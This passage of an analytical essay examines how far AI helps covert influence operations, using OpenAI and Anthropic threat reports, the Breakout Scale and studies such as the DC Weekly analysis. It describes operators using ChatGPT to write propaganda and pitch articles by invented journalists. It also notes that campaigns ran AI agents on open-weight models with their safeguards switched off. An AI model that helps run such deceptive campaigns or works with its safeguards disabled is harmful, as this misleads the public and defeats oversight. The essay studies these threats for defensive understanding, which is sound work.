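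The operators told their superior that some schools had done as the email asked and sent back photographs. The Peruvian outlet *Extra* reported on one such event. A Polish news site picked up the story on 2 July, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for people who professed support for Bandera, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators had tricked Peruvian schools into supplying evidence for a story about Ukrainian extremism that was likely to cause the most anger in Poland.

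OpenAI warned that the operators claimed credit for some events they had no part in, and that their accounts of their own impact "cannot be taken at face value". For example, they told their superior that they were behind a false story about the Argentine president, Javier Milei, buying Cartier collars for his dogs. Others had already linked that story to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin. The Dark Clark operators also asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. OpenAI could not tell whether they belonged to it or were claiming its successes as their own to impress their boss.

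The Lima story has better support than the operators' word. On 20 July 2026, UGEL 06, a local school authority in the city, warned head teachers about a forged letter (*Oficio Múltiple N.º 00018-2026-MINEDU/VMGI-DRELM-UGEL06/DIR*, 2026). The letter, made to look as if it came from the regional directorate, ordered schools to hold a classroom activity, supposedly in coordination with the Ukrainian embassy. This closely matches the operators' account, but the connection is an inference, and the warning cannot establish who sent the letter. The warning went out more than two weeks after the story had appeared in Poland.

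The operation meets the scale's criteria for Category Five because a politician amplified its material, but it is a weak example of the category. NPR described one politician's reaction and no widespread coverage after it, whereas Jeremy Corbyn was leading his party into a general election when he held up the leaked trade papers. The rating also applies only to the episode with the schools and does not mean that people read the Center's 60 articles.

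One could also argue for Category Six, because schools held real events in response to a forged instruction. But the operators needed those events to create the story. Category Six would fit much better if Poland had adopted the entry ban after the story spread.

### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators in the same report invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, then to write emails pitching them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under these names, published or syndicated by roughly a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The investigators thought this looked like the work of a commercial firm running a campaign for a client, but they could not identify the firm.

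The outlets were mostly small or medium-sized and covered international affairs. One had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 articles by four of the seven invented authors and has since removed their author pages. A fifth posted in the community section of *Daily Kos*, a progressive American site, where anyone can sign up and publish without staff reviewing posts first.

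Some of these placements deserve more weight than others. An editor at Middle East Monitor presumably read the articles and decided to run them, which is the kind of uncritical pickup Category Four describes. A post in the *Daily Kos* community section is closer to a social media post, since nobody at the site chose it. The outlet with 2 million followers may have shown the articles to only a fraction of them, and Johnson reported that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. OpenAI's rating of Four is fair for the articles that editors accepted, but weak evidence that many people read them.

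The operators also used ChatGPT to generate batches of comments in English and Persian. These got relatively few likes, views or replies, and OpenAI put them in Category Two. Comparing them with the articles is useful because the same people used OpenAI's models for both. The articles went through editors who already had readers, while the comments had to attract their own. But an article also takes more work than a comment, and the scale favours press coverage, so the choice of route can't explain the whole gap in the ratings.

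### What AI contributed

In most cases OpenAI did not see the Dark Clark operators using its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny. The episode in Lima depended on a plausible email address, schools that complied and an old grievance between Poles and Ukrainians, none of which required a language model. OpenAI compared the Social Research Center to a 2020 Russian operation that predated ChatGPT and posed as an independent news outlet.

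Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians were using AI as a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught". Their most successful operation therefore offers little support for the idea that AI gets propaganda to a large audience. If anything, ChatGPT was more useful to the investigators, who could read the operators' accounts of what they had been doing.

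In the Iranian case, however, Linvill said AI was valuable to the operators "above and beyond just being a shortcut", because it gave them articles that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation like this one would have struggled a lot more a few years ago.

This is a problem for Nimmo's division between production and distribution, because better writing can improve both. An editor who receives an article from a stranger has little to judge it by except the text and the accompanying email. If the English is clumsy, the editor may turn it down, and the article never reaches the outlet's readers. Even Sponsored Discontent, which seems to have paid for publication, needed Spanish that a news site would be willing to print.

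Linvill's explanation is plausible, but nobody has shown how large the effect was. The operators might have managed with a good human translator, at greater cost. It would help to know how many of their pitches editors rejected and how well they did before they used ChatGPT. Their comments went almost unnoticed, so fluent English was not enough by itself.

AI probably helps most when someone has to approve the text before an audience sees it. An editor may accept a well-written article and bring it to thousands of regular readers. But hardly anyone sees the posts of a fake account with few followers, however well ChatGPT writes them. OpenAI's unsigned October report takes a view close to Nimmo's. It describes both operations as very similar to complex ones "of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. For the Iranian operators, that work included getting text accepted by an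 editor.

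## How far can OpenAI's own reports settle the question?

Most of the evidence for Nimmo's view comes from OpenAI, which sees only what people do with its own models. Nimmo acknowledged this at OpenAI's June 2026 event, saying the reports describe "our little slice of the AI world". OpenAI also has a commercial interest in what people think of AI. Its ratings measure only how far a campaign spread.

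### Operations on other models

An operation gets into OpenAI's reports only if its operators used OpenAI's models and the investigators caught them. Better operators may avoid both, since someone careful enough to run an open-weight model privately is probably careful in other ways. The low ratings could therefore partly reflect who gets caught. Nimmo pointed out at the event that a large operation is easier to detect because it gives off a large signal, but this helps OpenAI only if the operation uses its models.

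Some operators clearly use other models. OpenAI noted in June that China's "cyber special operations" favour locally installed Chinese models, and could not explain why two newly discovered Chinese operations had used ChatGPT instead. In September, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used open-weight Chinese models to build AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

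That goes well beyond asking ChatGPT for 30 comments and pasting them under a post. Frenkel and colleagues, who relied partly on anonymous US officials, called the campaigns crude. Their account suggests that OpenAI's cases understate how much of the work AI can now do, but it is not evidence that open-weight models attract larger audiences.

A good defence of Nimmo's view is that a campaign can hide its prompts but not a large audience. If operators using open-weight models often reached Category Four or above, newspapers and politicians would be repeating their material where researchers could find it. But someone would still have to recognise it as the work of a covert operation. The story about the Lima schools had been in the Polish press since July 2026 when OpenAI tied it to a Russian operation in October, with the help of the operators' own reports.

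It is harder still to tell whether AI was involved. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, could date one Russian site's switch to AI because its operators had published articles with the model's notes still in them. Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that leaked internal documents exposed GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seems to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. According to a Lawfare podcast, the documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates fake personas.

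Researchers sometimes find such campaigns without a leak. Linvill's team at Clemson spotted the first 37 X accounts in an AI-enabled operation aimed at Iran, according to a Citizen Lab passage that a reader quoted under Schneier on Security's *AI-Enabled Influence Operation Against Iran* (2025). But AI has removed much of the advantage investigators had when bot networks repeated themselves, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026). Danny Citrinowicz, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, said in The Jerusalem Post that nobody can systematically identify AI-driven influence campaigns today.

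If AI had made breakout easy, outsiders would probably have noticed many more large covert campaigns by now. They would find it much harder to tell how much AI contributed to the campaigns that did break out, because an article drafted with an open-weight model can look just like one by a competent writer.

### OpenAI and the data centre debate

In June 2026 OpenAI published a report on two clusters of accounts, both probably in China, that had used ChatGPT to attack American technology policy. Operators in the first cluster campaigned against data centres, which OpenAI needs in large numbers. OpenAI linked the second to a smear campaign against the company itself.

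OpenAI called the first cluster "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and reached ChatGPT through VPNs, since OpenAI does not offer it in China. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports. The investigators concluded that the operators probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Some of these dealt with a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power companies bid to guarantee supply at peak demand. The operators took their material from a genuine regional newspaper and posted the results on X beside links to real news stories.

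The same operators also targeted Chinese people abroad. They asked ChatGPT for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", but it refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks. They posed as Chinese immigrants and drafted messages to a YouTuber, hoping to get a former Chinese police officer in the United States to talk about the country's "dark side".

In one of their work reports, the operators planned to build believable everyday personas on Facebook, have the accounts interact with one another, buy advertisements, and keep spare accounts in case of bans. But at the OpenAI event, Zhang said some of the tweets had only about three views, and guessed that these came from himself, Nimmo checking his work, and the operator making sure the post had gone up.

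Operators in the second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate technology. They told ChatGPT to draw President Trump and leave out Xi Jinping. One user called their accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Other requests used terms from China's public security system, such as risk assessments of protests and petitioning, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for.

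The evidence linking this cluster to the smear campaign is indirect. From late 2025, a set of X accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI said was entirely false. None appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. But they repeatedly amplified the cluster's accounts, and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted the post looked fake and dated from late 2025. One operator running both groups is a reasonable explanation, though two networks with similar aims might also amplify each other.

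OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One. It published no rating for "Data Center Bandwagon" in either the full report or the separate case study, *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). CyberScoop's *‘Likely’ Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT to stir debate on data centers* gives ratings of One and Two for the pair. A rating of Two would fit "Data Center Bandwagon", because Nimmo said its operators were active on both X and Facebook and that nobody was really picking up their posts.

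The report came out during a political fight over data centres. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality investing in a giant data centre in Utah, had accused two local organisations of opposing it on behalf of the Chinese government, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR story. One of them had revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with its revenue over the previous decade. O'Leary later said he had no evidence, and now faces a defamation lawsuit. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, argued that such accusations are appealing because they make dissent easier to dismiss.

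Several journalists were therefore suspicious of OpenAI's report. CyberScoop pointed out that the company "is not a neutral party". The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing "convenient for OpenAI". In PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*, Joshua Wolens predicted that the report would add to the story of foreign interference whatever its findings.

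Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites two Heatmap polls showing that American opinion turned against having a data centre nearby. Voters were evenly split in August 2025, but 71% were opposed by the following May. Posts viewed three times can't explain a shift that large. Linvill's team looked for a larger Chinese effort, and he told NPR, "We haven't found much." He said Chinese state media seemed more interested in promoting China's own data centres. He could not rule out quiet payments to American influencers, but saw no need for them when so many real people already held these views.

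Nimmo took a similar position, telling reporters that the operators were "jumping onto the bandwagon of a genuine and pre-existing domestic debate" and that he saw no sign of success. OpenAI's messaging around the report was sometimes less careful. At the June event the host, from the company's global affairs team, asked whether Americans were getting a taste of life in mainland China, where people "suddenly feel confused" and oppose things that might deliver life-saving cures. Nothing in the investigators' findings supports that idea, and Zhang then stressed that the criticism of data centres had not originated abroad.

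OpenAI's interest probably affected its choice of subject more than its findings. A company trying to exaggerate the threat would not have reported a Category One operation with almost no engagement. But OpenAI might not have given two failed campaigns their own report if the campaigns had attacked a policy that didn't affect its business.

OpenAI also has an opposing interest. It sells ChatGPT, so it benefits if people believe that propagandists gain little from using it. This interest matters more for judging how much AI helps them. Outsiders can check the view counts of posts that OpenAI identifies, but not whether it left out more successful cases.

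### Campaigns that don't need an audience

Some campaigns can succeed without spreading at all. OpenAI made this argument itself when it published the "cyber special operations" case in February 2026. In *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, wrote that people who still measure China's operations by likes and retweets are "missing the point". Baker proposed looking instead at "institutional capacity", meaning the standing organisation with thousands of accounts that the user in that case had described. Much of the organisation's work aimed to silence critics through false reports and threats.

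False reports work if they fool a platform's moderators, and a threat can work even if only its target reads it. The Breakout Scale could place such a campaign in Category Six if it had a concrete effect, but investigators would have to find that effect, and they might miss it if a frightened person just stopped posting.

Nimmo's argument about distribution is also weaker when the goal is intimidation. Operators who want to frighten one dissident already know where to send the message, so much of the work is writing a convincing threat or forging a document, and AI can help with both.

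But capacity is a poor measure of effect, because a large bureaucracy can waste a lot of effort. Most of the evidence for the size of this one also came from a single user's status reports. Four months later, OpenAI treated low engagement as evidence that the data centre campaign had failed. The two positions are consistent if the right measure depends on what the operators wanted. Reach is a reasonable test of an attempt to turn Americans against data centres, but a bad one for the abuse that the same operators aimed at Teacher Li.

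A story that does spread may matter without changing anyone's mind. Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren studied 11 false stories about President Zelenskyy of Ukraine from a Russian campaign called Storm-1516. They explained their method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). The stories contained words hardly ever used about Zelenskyy before, such as "yacht" or "Cartier", so the researchers counted the X posts about him that included those words before and after each story appeared. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for about 8% of all X posts about him, on average.

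Linvill thinks this can sway policymakers, who may mistake what people talk about for what they believe. A keyword count can include posts that mock a story, so it measures attention rather than belief. The Russians used influencers to get the stories to people likely to share them, which fits Nimmo's emphasis on distribution.

### Evidence from outside OpenAI

Linvill and Warren also worked on the study by Wack and colleagues, a rare comparison of a propaganda operation before and after it adopted AI. The study examined DC Weekly, a Russian-run site that posed as an American news outlet. At first its operators mostly copied articles from sites such as RT and The Gateway Pundit. From 20 September 2023, they used AI to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media with the slant they wanted. One of the first rewrites carried the notice, "This article has been generated using OpenAI's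 GPT-3 language model."

The researchers analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published about 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its operators had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier period before that as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

They also tested whether the articles covered a wider range of topics. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated the entropy of those shares:

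H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article on a single topic scores zero, and one that mixes many topics evenly scores high. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. The score measures variety within each article, so the rise is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered more subjects.

To test persuasion, the researchers took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and asked 880 American adults how much they agreed with an article's main claim after reading it. Both sets of articles raised agreement substantially. The older articles raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods.

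AI seems to have let the operators publish far more without an obvious loss of quality, although the researchers could not rule out other changes inside the operation. They did not measure how many people read the AI-written articles. The operators themselves created the site's best-known success, a false story that Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of Congress. The researchers think the routine articles mainly served to make the site look genuine. AI similarly helped make the invented journalists of Bogus Bylines look genuine.

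Experiments also suggest that AI can write effective propaganda. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles by foreign propagandists and GPT-3 in a survey of Americans. GPT-3's articles were highly persuasive, and when a person improved the prompt or selected the best results, its articles were sometimes as persuasive as the originals. Today's models write much better than GPT-3. More recent research has found that conversations with AI can shift voters' preferences between candidates, as the Cornell professor David Rand discussed in *The Persuasion Machine* (Rozenshtein, DiResta and Rand, 2026).

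In an experiment, however, the researchers supply the audience. A propagandist with a persuasive chatbot would still have to get strangers to talk to it. *Don't Panic Yet*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, similarly lists the difficulty of reaching target audiences among the reasons people overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections.

Ordinary chatbots may offer a way around this, because people already ask them questions. In October 2026 a video, probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, as Brandt described in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The Breakout Scale has no obvious category for a claim that a chatbot can repeat to many people separately, in answers that no outsider sees.

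AI agents might also ease the distribution problem if they could build real followings. They could run hundreds of personas for months, track which posts people responded to, and adjust what they post. The crude campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described are at most an early step towards that.

Other analysts still mostly describe AI as an improvement to existing methods. The security company Recorded Future concluded in *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* that AI had strengthened Iran's tactics without fundamentally changing the strategic logic behind them. The summary of Renée DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) says that AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns influence public opinion. DiResta, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, also points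 to Iranian state propagandists who used Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. Nimmo uses the word "evolution" to reassure people, but Senator Mark Warner meant it as a warning when he called this kind of help with planning and targeting "a significant evolution in the threat" in Drozdiak (2026), *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*.

Anthropic's cases fit less well with the idea that threat actors only "bolt AI onto old playbooks". In 2025 the company described an influence-for-hire service that let Claude decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. Later that year it reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign. In its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling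 gap" between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. Its examples included a hacktivist who sustained attacks on several victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

The methods in these hacking cases may be old, but far more people can now use them, which the phrase "old playbooks" does not capture. Influence operations have changed less, and Nimmo's argument about distribution helps explain why. A fake American account with perfect English still needs people to listen, while code can break into a computer whether or not anyone finds it credible.
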